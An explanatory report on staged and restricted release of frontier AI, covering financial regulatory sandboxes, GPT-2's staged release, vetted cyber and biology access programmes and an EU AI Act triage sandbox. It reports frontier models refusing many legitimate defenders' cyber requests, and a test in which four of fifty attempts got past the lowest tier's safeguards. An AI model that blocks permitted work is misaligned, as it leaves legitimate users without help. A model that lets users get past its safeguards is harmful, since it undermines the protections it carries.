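# Shielded early deployment settings for frontier AI systems

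## What a shielded setting is and which pressures it removes

Developers of frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, often release a new system in stages, and may start with a group of organisations they have chosen. A regulator may let a firm try a product on real customers before the firm meets every requirement. A hospital or ministry may start with one department. In each case people use the system for real purposes, but under arrangements meant to ensure that a failure does less damage than it would on the open market.

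A shielded setting is a bounded form of real use in which its operators deliberately reduce at least one of three pressures: market, legal or risk. It comes in three main kinds. Under restricted access, a developer releases a model only to users it has selected or vetted, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises time-limited testing of a new product under an agreed plan. A pilot is a trial of a system in ordinary work with a limited number of users, sites or tasks. All three differ from general availability, which is release to any customer who accepts the standard terms. Innovation studies call such a protected space a niche, where a new technology can develop before it faces full competition, but that literature is outside the scope here.

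### Real use, laboratory tests and software sandboxes

In a laboratory test, engineers run the model on a set of problems or hired testers try to make it misbehave. Nobody depends on the result, so a bad answer harms no customer. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) calls a technology experimental while people have too little operating experience with it to judge its benefits and risks. The paper explains that simulations and laboratory work help, but much of the uncertainty shrinks only after the technology enters society. A new bridge of a known design is not experimental in this sense, but Google Glass was, and so is a new frontier model.

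A software sandbox isolates a program from the rest of a computer so that faulty or hostile code cannot reach other files or the network. A regulatory sandbox has nearly the opposite purpose of bringing a product into contact with customers. The two can coincide, as when an office pilots an AI agent that runs inside an isolated machine, but either can exist without the other.

AI policy uses "sandbox" for two different things, which causes confusion. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) separates regulatory sandboxes, where a provider works with a public authority on how the law applies, from technical ones, where engineers measure properties such as accuracy and bias outside the formal legal framework. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, made a similar distinction in 2015. Its paper *Regulatory sandbox*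 proposed a "virtual sandbox" in which firms would test products on public or shared data without entering the market. This removes the danger to consumers but also most of the conditions of real use, so a purely virtual sandbox is a laboratory test.

### The three pressures

Market pressure comes from customers, rivals and the need for revenue. A company that sells to everyone has to keep the service running, answer complaints and match competitors' new releases. If it limits access to fifty chosen users, it can survive an outage or redesign the product overnight. A shielded setting mainly relieves pressure from customers, because rivals keep working and most of the revenue comes later.

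Legal pressure comes from fines, the need for approval before sale, and liability to people whom the product harms. Much of it comes from uncertainty about what the rules require. The FCA cited evidence from medical technology and biopharmaceuticals that such uncertainty can lengthen the time to market by about a third, at a cost of about 8% of a product's lifetime revenue, and can lower company valuations by about 15%. These figures are at best a rough guide for software. *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (2026) reviews AI literature that often presents supervised sandboxes as a way to reduce regulatory uncertainty, though without comparable figures.

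Risk pressure is the prospect of misuse and accidents at scale. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 conversations has roughly a one in ten chance of producing any such advice, while a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about a thousand instances daily. Vetting users further reduces the risk of misuse, if the vetting works. However, a trial small enough to limit harm will often fail to reveal the fault.

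| Setting | Market pressure | Legal pressure | Risk pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Falls in part: the developer serves few customers. Rivals and the need for revenue remain. | Stays: a developer cannot exempt itself from the law. | Falls: users are few and vetted. Leaks and misuse by an approved user remain possible. |
| Regulatory sandbox | Mostly stays: the firm still has to find customers and partners. | Falls, by an amount that varies between programmes. Liability to customers remains. | Falls: the plan limits scale and adds safeguards. Participants can still suffer harm. |
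| Pilot | Falls in part: the user organisation has not yet committed its whole budget or service. The supplier still wants the contract. | Stays: data protection, employment and liability law apply as usual. | Falls: few users, sites or tasks. Those inside the pilot, and the people they serve, remain exposed. |

The FCA planned several forms of legal relief for firms in its sandbox. A firm without a licence could obtain a restricted authorisation, with requirements proportionate to the test. A licensed firm could ask for guidance on how the rules applied to it, a waiver of particular rules, or a letter stating that the FCA would take no enforcement action over the test. The letter bound only the FCA, so customers could still sue. The FCA also could not waive rules that came from EU law. Researchers disagree about whether sandboxes under the EU's AI Act can relax any rules. Ahern (2025), in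 *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, says that they cannot, while Buscemi and colleagues hold that authorities may grant temporary derogations under certain conditions.

Relieving one party of a pressure may shift it to another. Under an FCA waiver, for example, the firm would have more room to experiment, but the statutory compensation scheme would cover its customers only if the firm had also breached general law, such as through negligence. The FCA therefore tied relief to safeguards. In its example of automated financial advice, a firm would offer the service to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers would review each piece of advice before any transaction went through.

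### The Collingridge dilemma

The usual argument for why regulators and the public should accept such arrangements starts from a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in 1980. Early in its life a technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). The technology is entrenched by then, because firms have built products on it, workers have changed their habits, and investors have money at stake.

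Generative AI fits the pattern well. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) relays the observation that generative AI's rapid rollout outpaced policy, and that many risks became apparent only after wide deployment. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that continuous deployment in high-stakes sectors worsens the Collingridge dilemma, but notes that Collingridge never thought it insurmountable.

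One response is to get better at predicting a technology's social effects while it is being designed. Van de Poel describes several decades of such attempts, but doubts that prediction is enough, because some effects still come as a surprise and dramatic scenarios draw attention away from more likely problems. In nanotechnology, for instance, people worried about tiny self-copying robots that would consume the planet. Another response is to legislate before the technology is established, which is how Ahern reads the AI Act. Van de Poel instead favours introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting, an approach with roots in the work of the philosopher Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom.

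A bounded trial eases both halves of the dilemma. It provides experience of real use, which reduces the shortage of knowledge, while few people depend on the system and it is still easy to change. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision, which a trial keeps low. If twenty caseworkers in a benefits office have used an AI system for three months, the office can withdraw it and retrain twenty people. Once the office has closed its old system and rewritten its procedures, withdrawal is much more expensive. The trial also reveals things that designers would not think to test. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace*, which applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, notes that people do not always use a technology as its engineers intended.

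The argument holds only if the step is small and reversible. A developer can cut off access to a model in an afternoon if it runs the model on its own servers, but it cannot take back published weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Competition also weakens the argument. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge saw competition as an obstacle to changing course, because rivals concentrate on improving their current path and stop exploring others. A company with a close rival may well treat its trial as a wait before a launch it has already decided on.

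A trial can also put people outside it at risk. In medicine, the patient who consents usually bears the risk, but the risks of technology are often collective. Van de Poel argues that informed consent is then unworkable, because organisers cannot identify everyone the trial might affect, and asking them all would give each person a veto. Genus and Stirling remark that Collingridge's work offers no way of deciding in advance who counts as affected. If the trial involves an AI model that is good at finding security flaws, those affected would include computer owners who have never heard of the trial.

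### From clinical trials to the first regulatory sandbox

Sandboxes for financial services were modeled on clinical trials. In 2014 the British finance minister asked the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, to review financial technology. *FinTech Futures*, the resulting report (March 2015), proposed that firms try new services on real customers under conditions like those of a clinical trial: ethical approval, an agreed protocol, provisional licensing and detailed oversight by regulators. It called the places where this would happen "sandboxes". According to the government's case study, *Science advice driving innovation* (2025), the Budget of the same month asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to work out the details.

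The FCA's version kept much of the medical model, including entry criteria, a plan fixed in advance, a provisional licence in the form of restricted authorisation, and a final report. The FCA considered admitting only customers who had given informed consent, as in a clinical trial. But it thought that less sophisticated customers might not understand which rights they were giving up, and that cautious ones would stay away, which would distort the results. It preferred to decide on customer protections case by case. Its outline of the procedure includes outcome measures but does not mention a comparison group, so an FCA test yields weaker evidence of cause and effect than a controlled medical trial.

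The FCA's sandbox, the first of its kind, opened for applications in June 2016. *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) records 146 applications for the first two rounds, each of which had a six-month test period. The FCA accepted 50 firms, and 41 of them had tested or were testing by the time of the report. The other nine dropped out for reasons that included failing to secure the partners they needed. Every firm had to prepare an exit plan for closing its test at any point with little harm to customers, and one firm used its plan because too few consumers took up the product. The sandbox eased legal requirements for these firms, but they still had to attract customers. Buscemi and colleagues report that more than 70 jurisdictions had adopted regulatory sandboxes by the early 2020s.

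### GPT-2 and staged release

AI developers adopted bounded release for a different reason, which was concern about misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. The plan for what would follow was loose at first. MIT Technology Review reported that in May OpenAI revised its stance on withholding the model and adopted what it called a "staged release".

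The stages were four sizes of the same model, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI released the 124 million parameter version in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. The full 1.5 billion followed on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that text quality tends to improve with size, so experience with a smaller model could inform the decision about the next. Meanwhile, four research institutions worked with OpenAI on the larger versions, under a non-commercial agreement, through a secure interface, or both. This was an early form of restricted access, but it was close to laboratory testing because the partners studied the model more than they used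 it.

Their findings informed the decision. Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the next size up 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI treated the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the largest. A centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that further training could make the model produce extremist propaganda, which was a reason against release. OpenAI also reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, but its monitoring relied on public discussion, and Solaiman and colleagues concede that state-backed groups are much harder to observe.

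OpenAI also did not control how soon others would have comparable models. By August, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other organisations had released larger language models. OpenAI finished its staged release anyway, in part to give others a complete test case. Later attempts to limit access could end sooner. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI at first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

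The FCA and OpenAI were guarding against different dangers, but four questions apply to both arrangements and to the newer ones for frontier AI: who gets in, what the setting relaxes, what people learn from it, and how it ends. The answers constrain one another. For example, a developer that admits only security experts can safely relax more, but it will learn little about how ordinary users behave, which matters most when the restrictions end.

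## How developers choose early users and what those users get

Restricted access gives selected users either a model that nobody else can use or an ordinary model that blocks fewer of their requests. The most developed programmes are in cybersecurity, where the skills that help defenders find and fix software flaws also help attackers exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models therefore block most cyber work. Much of this blocking is done by classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. Legitimate users are affected too, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models.

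Anthropic and OpenAI both responded by relaxing the blocks for vetted users, but at first they chose those users differently. Anthropic picked organisations whose software mattered to the most people, while OpenAI took applications and checked who the applicants were and what they wanted to do. By the end of 2026 the two approaches had become much more alike.

### Project Glasswing: selection by systemic importance

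On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. The company did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners. Seven are large technology companies (Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), and two, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* calls the group "handpicked".

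In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. They came from more than 15 countries and from industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Many were suppliers whose code other organisations rely on. The common criterion, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), is that a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most partners, but did not explain how it made the estimate.

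Under this rule, Anthropic could protect many people while giving a dangerous tool to few, because when the maker of an operating system repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. But a small town's water utility benefits only if one of its suppliers is a partner. An organisation can also be important without guarding its accounts well, and the June group had to meet security requirements before Anthropic gave it access.

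Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, the freely shared code on which most other software depends. Anthropic expected them to examine compiled programs without seeing the source code, secure individual devices and carry out penetration tests (simulated attacks). It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of one. Partners would share what they learned with one another where they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. By July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

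In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, too many for it to select individually. It then planned to give more people the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest danger because a malicious user can try to steer the model, while someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so. From August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan could run Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, inside a scanning product called Claude Security. The product checks code that the customer owns and returns findings with suggested fixes, which a person must approve. Anthropic also began working with security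 companies to build Mythos 5 into their products on similar terms.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak: selection by identity and purpose

OpenAI already had a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber when Anthropic announced Glasswing. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a framework based on identity and trust. Vetted defenders received fewer refusals on tasks such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works. OpenAI still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems.

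In May OpenAI added a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. The selected users therefore mainly got fewer refusals, whereas Glasswing's partners got a model much more capable than any on general sale. OpenAI trained the successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to be more capable as well as to refuse less.

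That model arrived in August, when OpenAI added two access tiers to Daybreak, its cybersecurity suite, which now includes Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends that most defenders start with Daybreak Blue, which is for work such as secure code review and incident response. Daybreak Red is for authorised vulnerability research, security testing and exploit validation (confirming that an attacker could use a flaw). OpenAI warns that Daybreak does not remove all safeguards or refusals, so Axios overstated the change when it described Blue as access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails.

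As of 30 November 2026 the tiers worked as follows. "Standard" covers users without approval and approved users who have Daybreak switched off.

| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported general models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
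| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, only for customers with existing approval |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval for this model |

A Blue user must therefore choose between OpenAI's newest general models with ordinary safeguards and somewhat older ones that refuse less. The gap may narrow, because OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users.

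Every Daybreak control is off by default, even after approval. An owner of the organisation's account must first enable Daybreak for particular people or projects. Anyone who signs in to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, through ChatGPT must then turn on a switch before making a request. Software that calls the newer models directly must specify the Daybreak setting in each request. An organisation can therefore reduce refusals for its security team while keeping the standard safeguards for the rest of its staff.

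OpenAI bars approved users from putting Daybreak in customer-facing products, reselling it or letting outsiders use it. A company that wants to serve customers has to go through a separate Daybreak Partner Program. According to Axios, the August expansion let companies such as Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks build the models into security products and managed services.

### The Cyber Verification Program

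Anthropic promised its own application-based scheme, the Cyber Verification Program (CVP), in a footnote to the Glasswing announcement. The company was planning new cyber safeguards for its Opus models, and the CVP was for professionals whose legitimate work those safeguards would hamper. At first the programme had a single level, which reduced the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, and only Glasswing's partners had access to Mythos. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic merged the CVP and Glasswing into one programme with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms that applied at the start of December.

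| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, triage and validation of vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and the development of exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight operating systems |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
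| Approved users | No default limit; individual approval covers one person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though high demand was causing delays | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

Glasswing's members move into Specialized Access and need no new approval for the models they already use. Everyone else has to show that they have authority to test the systems involved and that Red Team Access is too narrow for the work. Operating critical infrastructure, such as a power station, is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects most of these operators to use the Defense tier.

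Anthropic tested the tiers on CyScenarioBench, ten challenges that each require a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each challenge five times. Without CVP access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) notes that the model completed the same share with no safeguards.

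The test used offensive tasks, so the 46 blocks support the Defense tier's design. They are weak evidence of how often a hospital analysing malware would be blocked needlessly, and Anthropic warns that some permitted work will still be blocked. Four successes in 50 also mean that a determined user of the lowest tier would sometimes get past the blocks. In the Red Team tier, the automatic blocks gave no protection on this test, although Anthropic says the tier still blocks actions such as deploying ransomware. Safety there depends largely on admitting the right people and monitoring what they do.

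Anthropic offers the same models, including Mythos 5.2, in every tier but varies the safeguards. OpenAI varies both the models and the safeguards. It reserves its specialised cyber models for Red, and most Blue users do not get reduced refusals on its newest general models.

### From application to removal

An organisation applies once, through an administrator, and describes the security work it intends to do. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, the identity-verification company Persona then asks the organisation by email to complete a "Know Your Business" check. OpenAI itself then decides whether the applicant is eligible and suitable, and for which tier. Anthropic also uses Persona to verify Claude users, according to Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*.

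A genuine applicant can still be rejected. OpenAI weighs the intended use, the risk and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which is close to Glasswing's criterion. Buying a subscription or signing a contract does not guarantee approval. Under the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organisation may be rejected for several reasons, such as having its main business outside defence or operating where a government could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass the capabilities on.

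Anyone who steals an approved account also gets its reduced safeguards. OpenAI requires individuals to turn on its Advanced Account Security setting and register a physical security key, so that a stolen password is not enough to get in. Organisations with Red approval must enforce single sign-on, which puts every login under the organisation's control. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from internet addresses that the organisation has listed.

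Anthropic requires more of applicants at higher tiers. Defense applicants must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the passwords that software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, they must use phishing-resistant authentication and stop using long-lived keys. Red Team applicants must also confirm that they control the devices and outgoing network connections their testers use, and that they run background checks on staff. Anthropic relies partly on organisations' own attestations that these controls are in place.

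Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits the mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. The reduced safeguards apply only to cybersecurity, so a CVP member who asks about dangerous biology faces the same blocks as anyone else.

Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default people review its automated warnings. This is a drawback for some organisations, because a team that searches its own network for weaknesses leaves a record of them with Anthropic. Anthropic exempts organisations that already have permission to use its Fable or Mythos models without data retention. It also plans a service, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that would let eligible companies keep the records in cloud systems they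 control. OpenAI handles data retention separately, and approval for Daybreak does not by itself give a customer zero data retention.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it may remove users who serve customers without approval. Users can also lose access for administrative reasons. If a Red Team organisation that uses Anthropic's developer console exceeds its 75 seats, all its workspaces lose CVP access until it is back within the limit. An individual who turns off OpenAI's Advanced Account Security can lose Daybreak approval, and turning the setting back on does not restore it. They must verify their identity again and reapply, and approval is not guaranteed.

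### Three applicants

An independent researcher who looks for flaws in widely used software and reports them for rewards, for example, can apply for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, which reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The researcher must be at least 18, live in a supported region, pay for an eligible plan, buy a security key and pass an identity check. The standard safeguards still apply if the researcher asks GPT-6.2 Astra to analyse malware. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI says that some have it as an exception.

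Anthropic would ask an individual researcher for a government photo ID, and perhaps a live selfie, before granting Defense Access. Defense Access includes Mythos 5.2 and covers bug bounty work, as long as the researcher works independently and follows the bounty program's rules. The researcher could ask the model to confirm that a suspected flaw is real. Penetration testing and exploit development belong to the Red Team tier, which is closed to individuals. Beginners may have more trouble getting Defense Access, since Help Net Security describes the eligible individuals as researchers with a record of reporting vulnerabilities.

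A regional hospital's security team can get access more easily. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* lists regional hospitals among the critical infrastructure operators that can apply for Defense Access. The team could use the models to investigate a break-in, take apart the malware it found and judge which weaknesses to fix first, and every member of the team could have access. On Anthropic's Team plan, however, approval applies to everyone, so an administrator who wants to limit it to the security staff needs an Enterprise or API account. At OpenAI, the hospital would go through the business check and probably start with Blue.

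The hospital could not use Defense Access to stage an attack on its own network. It could apply for Red Team Access if it had an in-house team that mainly does offensive security work, which few regional hospitals are likely to have. If it hires outside testers, Anthropic expects the testing firm to apply instead.

That firm is the third applicant. Anthropic accepts any one of several proofs for Red Team Access, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A small firm with none of these can still qualify if it has existed for a year, has public information about its services, employs at least two certified testers and can show recent client work. While it waits for a decision, it can use Defense Access if it qualifies for that tier.

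Even then, the firm could test only its own systems. To work for the hospital, it would need another approval, usually for a "managed service". Anthropic aims to decide on such requests in about a week. Under that arrangement, the firm's staff would run the model and give the hospital a finished report, and the hospital could not prompt the model or see its raw output.

OpenAI's terms are harder for such a firm to use. Daybreak Red permits tests on someone else's systems if the tester has explicit authorisation, but OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services", which are the firm's whole business. The firm could use Red for its own research and defence, but it would need to ask about the Partner Program before using Red for client work.

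### Trusted access in biology

OpenAI runs comparable programmes for biology, where a model that helps design a vaccine might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers the company's general models to vetted organisations for purposes such as drug development, public health and biosafety. The research must fit the institution's mission, and the applicant must be authorised to act for the institution. Individuals cannot apply on their own behalf.

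The terms focus more on insider threats than the cyber programmes do. Applicants must confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls such as periodic access reviews, and a named person responsible for insider threats. They must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and customers other than some government bodies must cover third-party claims arising from use of their credentials in breach of the terms.

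OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of a separate model family for the life sciences. Discovery supports everyday work, such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. Research supports frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of organisations can use. Laboratories at US universities can apply through their lead scientist under an academic plan that does not include API access. As with Daybreak, users may not offer the models to outside customers.

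### Does vetting favour large applicants?

The main objection to all these programmes is that vetting rewards size and connections. This applied to Glasswing from the start, because its criterion of 100 million people affected selects large organisations by design. The first partners had a Mythos model in April, while Anthropic opened direct use of one to individual applicants only in October. Anthropic argues that a flaw in an operating system endangers far more people than a flaw in a small firm's website, so the maker of the operating system should have access first. That is a good argument for giving such companies earlier access, but a weaker one for keeping small users out once the most urgent repairs are under way.

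Open-source maintainers are the hardest case for a rule based on size, since a few volunteers may maintain code that runs inside thousands of products. Anthropic included the Linux Foundation as a launch partner, let maintainers apply for Mythos Preview through the Claude for Open Source programme, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it added a $35 million fund of usage credits. In October Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular security scans. OpenAI offers selected maintainers credits and conditional access to its Codex Security tool. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* also lets maintainers, nonprofits and critical infrastructure organisations request subsidised access.

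These offers address the complaint about money better than the complaint about access. Credits are of little use to a maintainer who fails the identity check, and the developer mostly chooses what to investigate in a free scan. But the lower tiers give individuals direct use of capable models with fewer blocks, and Anthropic accepts alternative proofs, so a competent small testing firm does not need an expensive accreditation. The complaint about access is strongest for the upper tiers. Individuals cannot enter them whatever their skill, and background checks and company-controlled devices are easier for an established employer to arrange.

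The rules don't show how often small applicants succeed. Britain's financial regulator published the numbers of applications and acceptances for its sandbox, but neither developer's programme pages give comparable figures. The main evidence is users' accounts, which come mostly from people with complaints. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a very large company says they got into Anthropic's programme at once, but OpenAI refused their application as an individual even though Persona's identity check had succeeded.

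OpenAI acknowledged a technical error in its verification process that affected individual accounts. It removed Daybreak Blue from those accounts, apologised and told the users to reapply. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user reports losing approval because of the error after having it for more than a month, then failing the new check. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Enterprise customers who think OpenAI has misjudged their eligibility can send a correction request to their account team.

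## How regulatory sandboxes work

A developer can set up restricted access alone, but a regulatory sandbox needs a public authority willing to supervise the test. The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, its own or shared with other states. The Act sorts AI systems by risk and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before a provider (the company that markets a system under its own name) can sell a high-risk system, the system must pass a conformity assessment, which covers requirements such as accuracy, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. The sandbox comes before the assessment and should make it easier to pass.

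### A hospital triage system in an EU sandbox

Suppose a company with 30 employees has built software for emergency departments. The software reads a nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs, then suggests one of five levels of urgency. It runs on a general-purpose language model that the company rents from a large developer. No hospital has bought it yet, but one would like to try it.

The software counts as high-risk because the AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses, and because software that guides treatment decisions is usually also a medical device that needs outside approval. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, settled that the company goes through the assessment for medical devices, which then also covers the AI Act's requirements.

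The company applies, alone or jointly with the hospital, to the authority that runs its national sandbox. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*, the authority has three months to decide, and a small company pays nothing unless the authority has exceptional costs to recover. Under Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, the EU's common rules for AI sandboxes, the applicant must show that its product is not yet on the market or has changed enough to need a new check (as summarised in Newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek news report). Ahern cites the OECD's view that sandboxes are most useful for technologies close to market, and thinks early prototypes belong in a laboratory or testbed.

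Once the company is admitted, it and the authority agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. The authority must involve the data protection regulator because the software processes patient records. It must also involve any other regulator whose field the software touches, which here means the medical device regulator. A cautious plan would expose patients to the software gradually. The software might spend two months rating the urgency of 20,000 old cases whose outcomes the hospital already knows. For the next two months, it could rate new arrivals without showing nurses the results. Nurses would then see its ratings for two months but still make the final decision. The plan should also define when to stop, for example if the software rates two patients in one week as non-urgent and both turn out to need intensive care.

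How much technical help the company gets depends on the sandbox. Buscemi and colleagues divide the sandbox process into 29 activities and distinguish a "core" sandbox, in which the authority gives legal guidance, from an "extended" one, in which technical experts also test the system for problems such as bias and weak security. This distinction is their own and has no legal force. The triage company could manage with the core version if it already had good test results of its own. Someone would still have to decide whether those results were good enough, and a single accuracy figure does not settle that. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an object detector that is right 99% of the time, which may be fine for a security camera but unacceptable for a self-driving car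 that has to notice pedestrians. In triage, the kind of error matters too, because sending a child with meningitis to the back of the queue is much worse than seeing a sprained ankle too early.

If the test reveals a significant risk that nobody can adequately reduce, the authority can suspend or end the test. It must then inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models.

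At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The public sees it only if the company and the authority both agree, according to the text of Article 57 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The company can give the report to a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products. The notified body must take the report "positively into account" and use it to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". But it makes its own decision and may ask for evidence that the sandbox did not produce. If the product passes, the company can attach the CE mark, which declares conformity with EU law, and start selling it.

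### What the AI Act relaxes

The triage company can try its software on real patients before it has passed a conformity assessment under the AI Act. It can do so because the Act's definitions do not count a real-world test that meets the legal conditions as putting a system on the market or into service. The Act is less clear about other work in a sandbox. Ahern concludes that the relevant provisions still apply to that work, because the Act protects participants from fines but not from a finding that they broke the law.

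Under Article 57, authorities may not fine a participant for breaching the AI Act if the participant keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to another law, such as data protection law, only if the authority responsible for that law actively helped to supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance. The triage company therefore has a strong reason to get the data protection regulator actively involved in the test.

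The company remains liable for damage. If a patient gets worse in the waiting room because the software underestimated how ill they were, the family can sue, and the company cannot defeat the claim merely by showing that it followed the plan. Ahern thinks this may deter applicants and suggests requiring participants to buy insurance, which is how the UK dealt with liability for automated vehicles in 2018. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so such claims depend on general liability law.

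Article 59 lets a sandbox participant reuse personal data, such as hospital records, to develop, train and test a system that serves a substantial public interest in certain fields, including public health. Data protection law otherwise restricts the use of records collected for treatment. The company must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the records in a separate, protected environment, and delete them afterwards. The processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people in the records. Article 59 could therefore cover rating old cases, but the company needs another legal basis once the software influences how long a patient waits. Ahern expects companies to find the exemption burdensome.

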